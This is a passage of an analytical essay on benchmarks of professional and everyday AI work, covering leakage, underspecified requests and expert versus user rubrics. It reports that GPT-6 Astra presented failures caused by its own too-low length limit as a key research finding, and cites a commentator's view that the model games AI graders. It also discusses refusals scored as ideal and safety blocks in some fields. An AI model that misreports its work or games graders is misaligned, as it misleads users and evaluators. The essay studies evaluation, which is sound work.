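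The gains can also be large and unequal. In a simulation, Xiao and Cheng gave half of the models an advantage on half of the questions, and the models' ranking changed noticeably only once this advantage reached about 16 percentage points. InfiMed-ORBIT gained 20 to 30 points on HealthBench-Hard without training on any test conversations. Developers all collect similar web pages, but each decides separately whether to train on HealthBench-style rubrics or buy GDPval-style tasks.

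A rubric is harder to memorise than the answer to a multiple-choice question, because the model has to remember a dozen or more requirements and work them into a coherent answer. Accidental exposure might therefore matter less on rubric benchmarks, while deliberate training might matter more.

### A direct test on expert rubrics

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured leakage on a medical benchmark with expert rubrics. They built 100 cases from real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and ten variants of each case with irrelevant details changed. Three doctors rated the benefits and harms of each action an answer might recommend, such as a particular blood test. In June 2026 the team published 30% of the cases with their rubrics and kept the rest private.

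They then deliberately leaked the public cases to two models. They put the cases and expert recommendations in Gemini 3.5 Flash's instructions, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples. Both models were nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the models that Wu and colleagues were evaluating showed this gap, and scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95.

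This is good evidence that the evaluated models hadn't memorised the public rubrics. It isn't very surprising, though, because the rubrics had only recently been made public and many of the models predated their release. The comparison also can't detect the kind of training in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, because a model that had learned what these doctors generally reward would improve on public and private cases alike.

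### What the defences cost

The simplest defence against leakage is to keep the test private. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has 240 projects from freelancers, such as animations, architectural plans and reports. Only 10 are public, and the official scores come from the other 230. There is also no detailed rubric to leak, because human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

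Keeping the tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them. Researchers found the contradictory, bundled and missing criteria in HealthBench and HealthBench Professional because OpenAI had published the rubrics. If the 230 private projects have similar faults, only Scale AI can find them. Readers also have to trust the owner to keep the test away from developers. That is hard to do when the owner sells training data, as Scale AI does, or builds some of the models being tested, as OpenAI does with GDPval's 1,100 private tasks. Letting an independent group inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement would help with both problems.

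Even a private test isn't completely private, because testing a model means sending it the requests, and the developer ends up with a copy unless it agrees to delete them. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of medical search tools not to keep any data from the test. A developer that saves the requests still doesn't have the rubrics, but it could pay its own experts to write some.

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only direct exposure to its items. The model may still have read the documents that an expert used to write a task, or may have learned the general pattern of the tasks by training on similar ones. Commercial imitations of GDPval therefore remain useful to a developer even if OpenAI never releases another task.

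Another defence is to keep adding new cases. LiveMedBench does this with online medical cases, so developers can test a model on cases more recent than its training data. The owner can publish every case in full, but the protection is temporary because, as *LeakScale* (2026) puts it, "every public evaluation begins an exposure lifecycle". The owner has to keep paying for new rubrics, and scores from different months are hard to compare because a lower score could mean that the new cases are harder. If a case comes from a public forum, a model with web access may find the replies.

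Rewording a benchmark's rubrics achieves very little on its own, because the model never sees them during the test. If it has memorised that the answer should mention the roof, it will also meet a reworded criterion about the roof. Rewording the request isn't reliable either. *CleanScore* (2026) trained a small model on 100 multiple-choice questions and then tested it on rewritten versions. When the answer options stayed the same, it got 98 of the 100 right. Rewording the options too cut the estimated benefit of having seen the questions from 49 percentage points to 24.

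A better method is to change the facts so that the right answer changes too, as in the edited lease. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated an experiment of this kind with 89 coding tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0% on versions with changed requirements or starting code. The new versions may be harder, which could explain part of the drop. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse on their variants, even though only irrelevant details had changed and most of the cases were private. A drop in one model's score is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless other models' scores drop much less.

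Changing the facts also needs an expert, who has to edit the lease, check that it still makes sense and write new criteria. The edited version then has to stay private so that it doesn't leak like the original, which means outsiders can't check it either.

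## Do fully specified requests test whether a model grasps intent?

A request can legitimately reveal what its writer wants by stating it, and GDPval's task writers did this thoroughly. They specified which files to use, what to produce and often how to lay it out, so a model can meet much of a request by following the instructions carefully. How well GDPval tests a grasp of intent therefore depends on how much its writers left for the model to infer.

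### Why models lost in 2025

The experts who compared GDPval deliverables also gave written reasons, which Patwardhan and colleagues used to find out why models lost. They read comments by hand and found that most complaints were about instructions, facts or formatting. They then used a language model to sort all the comments into these three groups and into narrower types, such as a missing file. In the first version of the analysis, each deliverable got at most one label, and none if the expert's reason was unclear.

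That version, from October 2025, reports that Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. Patwardhan and colleagues add that Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it, ignored the data supplied with the request, or used the wrong format.

A revised version of the paper is less clear-cut. It names only Gemini and Grok as losing mostly on instructions, but its detailed figures have more instruction errors than formatting errors for GPT-5 as well. In this table, the totals for instruction and formatting errors are sums of the narrower types:

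| Fault, as % of all samples | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a requested deliverable | 1.8 | 7.8 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Omits required content | 3.8 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 |
| Omits required visuals | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Delivers the wrong format | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| All instruction errors | 8.5 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 22.6 |
| All formatting errors | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
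| Factual errors | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Sorting comments like these involves judgment. An unreadable chart could count as a missing visual or as broken formatting, which might be why the two versions differ on GPT-5. Both versions report that Gemini and Grok had serious trouble following instructions.

The labels also seem to cover only a minority of the losses. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, but the faults in its column add up to less than 15%. If both figures are percentages of all its comparisons, more than 70% of Claude's losses have no label.

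Those unlabelled losses may be the most interesting for judging intent, because the analysis has no category for failures to grasp it. A grader might complain, for example, that a memo is accurate and complete but isn't what the client needs to hear. Nearly all the instruction errors are narrower failures, such as not producing a requested file. The exception may be "required content", which could include things that any professional would add without being told.

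### GDPval results since then

Scores rose quickly after the first test. Fortune (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 met or exceeded the human standard 70.9% of the time. Less than three months earlier, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had done so 47.6% of the time.

OpenAI has since turned to other tests of professional work. The launch page for its September 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of benchmark results but no GDPval score. In November, OpenAI reported results on its internal GDPval v2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models tested, 6.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points above GPT-6.1 Sol. The longer tasks in this version might leave more for the model to work out, but outsiders can't check this because the test is private.

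Outsiders can still run the public tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's automated version in November with a rating of 1866. That rating can't be compared directly with the 1890 that Claude Opus 4.8 had in early June on Artificial Analysis's *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, because the scale and the judges have changed since then.

Models have become much better at GDPval's tasks, but a model could improve this much just by carrying out detailed briefs more reliably, without getting better at working out what a person wants from a vague one.

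### How much do GDPval's requests leave out?

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval prompts supply the full context, while in real life it often takes effort to find out the context and decide what to work on. For example, a manager might ask an analyst for "the usual summary before Thursday's meeting". The analyst has to know which summary the manager means, who will be at the meeting, and that the finance director dislikes pie charts. A GDPval task would either state these details in the prompt or not test for them.

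OpenAI asked the graders whether each request contained the right amount of detail. For the gold subset, 89.1% of the ratings were "well-specified", 8.3% were "underspecified" and 2.7% were "overspecified". The figures for all 1,320 tasks were almost the same.

These ratings are the best evidence against the objection. Graders were to call a request "well-specified" if its instructions closely matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail. They could have called an unrealistically detailed request overspecified, but they rarely did. On this view, professionals get briefs like these, and a model that can handle them can do a real part of the job.

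I think the reply is only partly convincing, though, because graders saw a written brief and not the workplace around it.

A brief can be as clear as a professional would like and still be much clearer than the briefs professionals usually receive. The rating also doesn't cover what a worker already knows before reading the brief, such as what last year's report looked like or which of two managers will actually read the new one.

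GDPval's review process also made clear briefs more likely, because a colleague had to be able to complete each task with the material supplied. The rule is sensible for a test, but it excludes requests that only someone inside the organization would understand.

OpenAI could make these ratings more useful by publishing separate win rates for the underspecified tasks. The gold subset has only about 18 of these tasks (8.3%), so the standard error would be about 12 percentage points. The full set has about 111, which would reduce the error to about 5 points.

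Some GDPval tasks require the model to look for information. Epoch AI describes one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards, and the model is expected to find those standards on the web. But the request makes clear that the standards are needed. Looking up a public document is a different skill from working out that the client cares about something the request doesn't mention.

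Even a thorough brief leaves some things unsaid. A request for a PDF doesn't specify that it should have no stray black squares, but GPT-5 lost comparisons because of formatting faults like these. GDPval's experts compare whole deliverables, so they can penalise anything they dislike, whether or not the request mentions it. GDPval therefore tests the part of intent that most people in an occupation share, such as wanting a document they can send to a client. It is a much weaker test of what one particular client or manager wants.

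### What happened when OpenAI shortened the requests

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of context directly by writing shorter versions of the requests, which averaged 42% of the original length. They removed three kinds of detail:

- where to find specific data in the reference files
- how to approach the problem
- how to format the finished deliverable

Human experts graded GPT-5's work on the shortened tasks. The model did worse than with the full requests, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled in particular to figure out the context.

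OpenAI ran the experiment with shorter requests on an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates aren't comparable with GPT-5's main results. If GPT-5 won less than the 39.0% of comparisons it won in the main test, the reason could be the shorter requests, the different tasks, or both. Only a comparison with full-length requests for the same earlier tasks shows the effect of the missing details.

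Leaving out each of the three kinds of detail also tests a different ability. A model has to search the files if the request omits where the data is, and it needs professional knowledge if the request omits how to approach the problem. Omitting formatting details comes closest to testing whether a model grasps intent, but some preferences are impossible to infer. If a manager wants the totals in the first column and nothing in the files suggests it, putting them in the last column isn't a misunderstanding.

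A bigger problem is that Patwardhan and colleagues don't mention asking professionals to redo the tasks from the short requests. If the human deliverables came from people who knew the full context, GPT-5 was at a disadvantage. A professional given the same short request might also have done worse, perhaps by just as much.

A professional would probably have asked a question. GDPval gives the model one attempt and nobody to ask, so it has to guess. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. That sounds like the right behaviour, but a one-shot test can't reward the questions, and a model that stopped to ask might get no credit.

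Shorter requests may make grading less reliable, since physicians grading HealthBench answers disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked context. For a model that wins less than half of its comparisons, the extra grading errors would make the drop in its win rate look smaller than it is.

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-5 benefited from the detail in GDPval's requests. It doesn't show how much of that benefit came from not having to infer what someone wanted. GPT-5 is also an old model now.

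### AA-Briefcase

Some newer tests leave the model to find the context itself. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a test with 91 tasks across four business projects, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, with several tasks in each week. The model works through the weeks in order and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos, which graders check against a rubric.

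The projects come with thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* lists Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and large data exports. Working from these files is much closer to the analyst's situation than working from a GDPval brief. The finance director's dislike of pie charts might appear in a single message from three weeks earlier, and the model would have to find it and realise that it matters.

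At the launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate but met every criterion on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%.

Newer models have higher ratings. In September, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed 1662 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1562 for GPT-6 Astra. These ratings also depend on pairwise comparisons, so they don't measure how many tasks either model solved completely.

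The 91 tasks also come from only four fictional workplaces. A model that misreads one workplace's files could lose points on twenty or more tasks for the same reason, so the results are less precise than they would be with 91 unrelated tasks.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Unlike in GDPval, the organisation that wanted the result also judged it, so there was less need to guess what the client had in mind.

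Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if a person had submitted it.

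The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with far too much information, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. In another, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

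One would expect this pattern if models depend on being told what to do, but open-ended tasks may also just be harder. Epoch also lowered the average by removing a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it means 65% isn't an estimate of how much of Epoch's work they can handle.

In November, Epoch repeated the test with six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of capability. A gap this large suggests that the staff tasks measure something the index doesn't, though about eleven tasks from one research organisation can't show which model is better at office work.

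### GDPx

Scores are even lower on GDPx, the SemiAnalysis test with tasks of up to eight hours. When it came out on November 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was fifth with 10.9%.

These scores don't measure how well a model understands intent, because a model could understand perfectly what a chip designer wants and still be unable to design the chip. SemiAnalysis and 14 data suppliers built the 206 tasks to cover fields where the most advanced models are most valuable, such as chip design, quantitative trading and materials science. Kan and colleagues present the tasks' difficulty as the test's main advantage, because it leaves room to tell future models apart.

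Two features of the scoring lower the results further. Legal and financial tasks give no partial credit by default. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment, some models' safety systems block the work, so a model can fail because it understood the request and refused. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider either leaderboard defensible. That is reasonable for a buyer choosing a model, but neither leaderboard measures only whether a model grasps intent.

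### Why a low score can have several causes

All-or-nothing scoring alone can give good work a very low score. With 20 independent criteria, a model that has an 84% chance of meeting each one gets full marks only about 3% of the time. Fable 5's result on AA-Briefcase is therefore compatible with answers that met most of their criteria. However, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the tasks, so many answers were much worse than that.

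Task length has a similar effect. A model that understood the request can still fail a long task if it makes one mistake and doesn't notice it.

Models can score low on freelance projects even when no context is deliberately withheld. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in July 2026 the best model on the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5, produced work at least as good as the freelancer's on only 15.8% of projects. The best model scored 2.5% when the index began. A freelancer might have to interpret a client's brief, but making an animation is usually harder than working out what the client wants.

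A model can also be highly capable but poor at understanding what users want. GPT-6.2 Astra leads both GDPx and OpenAI's GDPval v2, but the AI commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would raise its scores on automated benchmarks without helping users. Kan and colleagues, who rank the model first, also find OpenAI's newest models very unpleasant to work with.

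These are impressions, and an unpleasant model doesn't necessarily misread requests. But they fit with Astra's weaker result on Epoch's staff tasks. If they are right, a model can lead a benchmark of difficult professional work and still be poor at noticing what the request leaves out, which is what the baker needs most.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

To find out how much a model loses by having to infer intent, researchers would need to change what the request states and keep everything else the same. The baker's task could have three versions:

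- **Stated.** The baker also asks who pays for repairs, whether there is a way out of the lease before five years, and what changes to request.
- **Original.** The baker asks only what they would be agreeing to, with the lease attached.
- **Buried.** The baker asks the same question, but the lease is somewhere among 2,000 emails.

The stated version gives away most of the rubric. That would be a leak in an ordinary test, but here it is useful, because it shows how well a model can do the work once it knows what the baker wants. The same graders would mark all the answers against the same criteria, with partial credit. Different lawyers would also attempt each version. The results might look like this, with invented scores:

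| | Stated | Original | Buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 63 | 60 | 55 |
| Lawyers | 95 | 90 | 85 |

The two models are identical on the original and buried versions, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them as equally good. But model A can do nearly all of the work when the baker says what matters, while model B has trouble reading a lease at all. The lawyers' scores show how much even a professional loses from the vaguer request, which gives a fairer measure of the model's own weakness:

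extra loss = (model's stated score − model's original score) − (lawyers' stated score − lawyers' original score)

The extra loss is 30 − 5 = 25 points for model A and 3 − 5 = −2 points for model B. Model B's figure doesn't prove that it understands bakers, because a model that scores low on the stated version has few points to lose. The method works best on tasks the model can already do with full instructions, which now include much of GDPval.

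The difference between the original and buried versions measures how much having to search lowers a model's score. Artificial Analysis could measure this on AA-Briefcase by running each task a second time with only the relevant files. Another version could let the model ask the baker questions, since a good question may be better evidence of understanding than a lucky guess.

OpenAI has already written short requests for an earlier version of GDPval's gold subset. The main thing missing is professionals to attempt them. At the median wages OpenAI uses, having professionals redo all 220 tasks would cost about $80,000, less than half the estimated cost of having experts grade one model.

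## Do professional requests stand in for what ordinary users want?

Most chatbot users aren't asking as professionals, so a test could perfectly measure how well a model handles professional requests and still miss what these users want. In GDPval, professionals write the requests they would make at work, which may have little in common with what anyone else asks. The bakery example has a different problem, because a lawyer wrote it in a baker's voice and may have imagined the baker wrongly.

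### What people ask for

Work makes up a shrinking share of ChatGPT use. Gizmodo, citing OpenAI's 2025 usage study, reports that about 47% of messages were about work in June 2024 and 27% a year later. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), later OpenAI data from 100,000 conversations show that work-related messaging kept declining through December 2025. The 2025 study drew on 1.58 million messages, and *What ChatGPT Users Want* lists the three most common purposes as guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%).

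These figures leave out a lot of professional use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage themselves. It excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use.

People use Claude for work more than for personal tasks or coursework. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. That leaves about 46% for work in both months. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use is about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people ask for business letters and slide decks less often, and for emotional support, medical advice and investment tips more often.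 Ordinary requests therefore vary with the product, and even with the day of the week.

### How professional tasks differ

Professional tasks differ from ordinary requests most clearly in subject. OpenAI picked GDPval's 44 occupations by their total wages, and they don't cover requests for help planning dinner or deciding what to say to a sister, which are a large part of what people ask for.

Professionals and ordinary users may make different requests about the same subject. Anthropic found that tax questions in the US were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An accountant's task in GDPval could test whether a model knows the tax rules, but it wouldn't test whether the model can explain them to someone who has never heard of a deduction and has one evening left to file.

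Professional tasks also call for much longer work. The average GDPval task takes a professional more than eight hours and ends in a finished file. Personal conversations with Claude most often produce an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%), and 6% produce a document. GDPval's format fits work conversations better, since 20% of them produce a document or report, but a lot of work use is for smaller things like emails and summaries.

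The wording is simpler too. Anthropic used a classifier to estimate the years of education needed to understand each request. The estimates were below 10 years for requests for recipes or guidance and above 16 for requests for academic papers. Claude's answers averaged about one year higher than the requests. Some of that gap only reflects the difference between hurried messages and polished prose, but a benchmark of carefully written professional briefs can't test whether a model handles hurried messages well.

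Finally, people exchange messages with a model over many rounds. The median conversation that produces a blog post or article in Claude's chat and Cowork products has 13 rounds. GDPval allows one attempt. PRBench has some longer conversations, but the median is a single message. In the longer ones, the earlier replies come from one of three open-weight models, so the model under test has to continue a conversation it might have handled differently from the start.

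The mix of work and personal requests can change which of two models ranks first only if each model is better at one kind. Suppose model A scores 80 on work requests and 50 on personal ones, while model B scores 70 on both. A ranks first on a benchmark of work tasks. But with ChatGPT's mix of June 2025, which was 27% work, B ranks first, averaging 70 to A's 58.

### Professionals writing as laypeople

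Some expert-written benchmarks include laypeople. Akyürek and colleagues label 26% of PRBench's finance questions and 47% of its legal questions as coming from non-experts, together about 390 of the 1,100 tasks. PRBench's rubrics can also reward an answer for suiting a non-expert.

Professionals wrote all the user messages in PRBench. Some of the questions came from their clients, which is better than pure invention, but a client's question still appears in the lawyer's words. A lawyer retelling it will tend to leave out irrelevant details and include the facts that matter legally. The questions also had to require substantial analysis or interpretation, while a real client might ask something much simpler and never mention where they live.

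HealthBench's lay users are another step removed from real ones, because a language model wrote most of the conversations. A typical lay user is a model's imitation of a patient whom a doctor thought worth including.

The best check on this imitation comes from Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*. The team, at Apple, had GPT-5.2 label the requests in six public sets of health questions. It classed 3,692 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations as coming from consumers. One of the other sets, MedRedQA, contains questions that real people posted on public forums where doctors answer. Some of the percentages below are calculated from the team's counts:

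| | HealthBench, lay users | Real forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 3,692 | 5,081 |
| Technical wording | 6% | 12% |
| Short message | 88% | 5% |
| More than one turn | 41% | 0.2% |
| Includes lab results | 2% | 18% |
| Lists medications | 7% | 40% |
| Mentions anxiety | 2% | 11% |
| Mentions the period after childbirth | 5% | 1% |

The imitation laypeople use technical language half as often as the real ones and volunteer much less about themselves. Someone inventing a patient can easily forget that a person who has had a thyroid condition for ten years knows the names of the drugs and the last three test results, and puts them in the post.

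The labels seem reliable enough for differences this large. A second model agreed with GPT-5.2 on 90% of them, and physicians judged 97% of a sample to be reasonable.

Forum posts differ from chatbot messages, though. A person posting on a forum may get only one reply from a doctor, so they have reason to include everything, while a chatbot user can add details later. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) studies real health conversations with chatbots and describes lay users' questions as open-ended and often ambiguous, with missing context. It criticises existing benchmarks for assuming a structured, professional setting. This criticism seems fair for exam questions and much of PRBench, but less so for HealthBench, where most messages are short and 41% of the lay conversations have several turns.

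The differences in subject are harder to explain by where people were writing. HealthBench's lay users mention the period after childbirth about seven times as often as the forum's, and anxiety about a fifth as often. Only 9 of them mention suicidal thoughts, compared with 62 on the forum. The forum's users may be unusual too, but chatbot users do ask about lab results, at least. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists interpreting them among the recurring themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app.

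Rajkomar and colleagues complain more broadly that managing chronic disease is the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the US but only 5.5% of the requests in the six sets. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor. A fairer comparison would use real health chats. Apple's team has published its labelling tools, so other researchers could run them on the roughly 11,000 such chats in public datasets.

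Even in a benchmark made from real chats, the user's messages would stay the same however good the model's replies were, whereas real users behave differently when the replies are different. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes research in which people talked to dermatologists disguised as a chatbot. These users sent more messages, and answered more of the questions they were asked, than people who talked to language models.

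### Why not let users set the standard?

The obvious alternative to expert-written rubrics is to have ordinary users decide what a good answer contains. The main objection is that they often can't tell when something important is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly describes a drug's benefits but omits a dangerous interaction. A patient has no reason to suspect the omission or look elsewhere, and might give the answer top marks.

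False statements are a similar problem. Rajkomar and colleagues point out that a doctor using a chatbot can recognise an implausible answer, while a consumer often can't tell a confidently stated mistake from good advice.

An automated grader also cannot easily replace the expert here. DeLucia and colleagues tested whether three models could tell complete answers to patients from incomplete ones without a physician's rubric. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case involving pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model listed different missing warnings, including one about pre-eclampsia.

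The best of these models, GPT-5 Mini, was never a top model and is now old, so newer ones may do better. But the result fits *RubricBench*'s finding that models apply rubrics much better than they write them.

These are good reasons to have an expert decide what an answer must include, but they don't show that an expert should decide everything else, such as its length or which extras are worth reading.

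### When experts ask for too much

An expert who lists everything relevant can reward an answer that the user wouldn't finish reading. HealthBench's designers knew about this risk. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the benchmark's seven themes as matching an answer's depth to the user's need and its language to the user's expertise. But a physician still judges how much depth an imagined patient needs.

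DeLucia and colleagues' data suggest that the physicians ask for a lot. The team took 1,281 HealthBench conversations in which a lay user sends one message in English, and used GPT-4.1 to check the "ideal" answer to each against the positive criteria in its rubric. The team called an answer complete if it met at least 75% of those criteria, and 77% of the ideal answers were incomplete.

In most of these conversations, even the ideal answer misses more than a quarter of the rubric's criteria. Weighting the criteria by their points made almost no difference. GPT-4.1 probably made some grading mistakes, and 75% is an arbitrary cut-off, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain a figure this high.

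The team's other dataset, MedExpert, used a narrower standard. Clinicians wrote 108 questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health, then checked 540 answers from five models for omissions. They rated each omission mild, moderate, severe or life-threatening, with mild defined as too minor to need any action. Only 34% of the answers had an omission worse than mild, even though one of the models was Llama 2 7B, which is small and very old.

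The two datasets have different questions and answers, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, many of HealthBench's criteria probably cover useful extras that a patient could safely do without. It would be odd if its ideal answers left out important safety information more often than an old, small model and its peers did.

Experts can also reward an answer for refusing to do what the user asked. Ravichandran and colleagues give the example of a HealthBench request that reads "Make a final cause for my headache I won't give you any more information". Their medical assistant earned all 10 points for a reply that said it couldn't give a diagnosis, listed some possible causes and recommended seeing a professional. A person who writes like that might want to know the single most likely cause, and an answer could name it with a suitable warning, though a doctor would say that the assistant's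 reply was the only responsible one, and may well be right.

Laypeople don't all want the same thing either. *Towards Better Health Conversations* mentions a study of symptom checkers that found a tension between getting information efficiently and being treated with empathy. A short answer that pleases one user could seem cold to another.

The direct test would be to have doctors and patients rate the same answers. No published study appears to have done this for HealthBench, or the equivalent with clients for PRBench. Ratings alone wouldn't settle the question, because patients would miss dangerous omissions and doctors might overlook that an answer is too long to be useful. A better test would check what people do after reading an answer, such as whether someone with chest pain goes to hospital, or whether a baker asks the landlord's agent about the roof before Friday.

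Some evidence suggests that testing with ordinary users would give different results from a benchmark. *What's Up, Doc?* cites a large user study which found that medical knowledge, as measured by synthetic benchmarks, couldn't explain the failures that occurred when real people used chatbots.

Benchmark builders could adopt MedExpert's severity ratings. Experts would write a criterion for any point whose omission could cause moderate harm or worse. Users would judge the rest, including whether the answer was short enough to read.

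### Everyday tasks, expert rubrics

Several newer benchmarks cover everyday rather than professional subjects, but experts still set the standard in some of them. For example, experts wrote the rubrics for the shopping and home-repair tasks in ACE (the AI Consumer Index), which Tkachenko and colleagues used. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a test from Tencent and Fudan University built on fragmented notes, everyday messages and records of people's activity. This material is much messier than a professional brief, but experts curated the test's 405 tasks.

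*LifeSearch*, also from Tencent, shows that experts' views can shape the tasks even when ordinary people supply the requests. Its 203 tasks began as requests from hired crowd workers. A language model removed any with unclear intent or too little context, and AI researchers kept those that were complex and clear enough to evaluate. Annotation experts then split each request into subtasks, added requirements to test chosen abilities, such as resolving conflicts between sources, and rewrote the result in the user's voice. The same experts wrote the 4,014 criteria. The process took more than 4,500 hours, or about 22 hours per task.

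The expert-written tasks may preserve what a crowd worker wanted, but they don't preserve the vagueness of the original request. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4%, and one common failure was stopping to ask for clarification. Penalizing this is reasonable when the task is already clear and nobody is there to reply, but it would be odd in a conversation with the original crowd worker. Higher scores also tended to go with longer reports, although some models with equally long output scored quite differently.

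Only one of the seven subjects in *LifeSearch* is everyday facts. The others are subjects such as company research, financial markets and academic literature, so it is closer to professional research than its name suggests.

### LifeVal

OpenAI released LifeVal in November 2026 to measure how well models handle everyday tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, OpenAI started from surveys of how people spend their time, then asked a demographically representative sample of 3,995 people what they would most like an AI assistant to help with. The resulting tasks include choosing a kindergarten after a move, buying groceries within a budget and sorting out government forms.

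This is a much better way to choose subjects than total wages if the aim is to cover what people want. It may also be better than counting messages, because usage data can't include things people want help with but have never asked for.

About 100 ChatGPT users wrote the tasks, the personal background they would give the model, and the rubrics. The people who wrote the rubrics therefore wanted the tasks done themselves, which isn't true of HealthBench, PRBench or *LifeSearch*.

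HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports, however, that these users needed evidence that they were experts or knew what the right answer looked like. For example, someone proposing a financial-planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years. That might describe an experienced client as well as a professional, so LifeVal requires people to have experience with a task, but not necessarily as professionals.

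Such a person is well suited to writing a rubric. A parent who has already found one kindergarten, for example, knows to ask about waiting lists. But the parent who most needs help is looking for the first time, doesn't know that waiting lists matter, and may describe the problem badly. In the bakery example, LifeVal's rules would favour a baker who had already signed several leases and who might therefore ask about the roof in the first message.

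GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, while GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%. Astra scored 93.1% on the kindergarten task and 90.4% on a meal plan for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. Playtech's *ChatGPT vrea să îți facă viața mai ușoară* (2026) says that, along with the meal plan, the model prepared questions for the parent's medical team. An expert might require that sort of addition, and here it came up in a test that users wrote.

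It's hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to other people's everyday tasks, because OpenAI had been using LifeVal for a year to guide improvements to its models and hasn't released the full set of tasks or the grading code. About 100 people wrote the tasks, so the tasks also can't represent the habits of a billion users, even though the survey behind them was representative.

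### CoVal

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI project, recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries without requiring any knowledge of the subject. Each participant saw up to 20 requests on sensitive topics, ranked four answers to each request, and rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also write their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests.

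One version of the dataset, CoVal-full, keeps all of these criteria, including ones that contradict each other. Each criterion that an answer meets contributes:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

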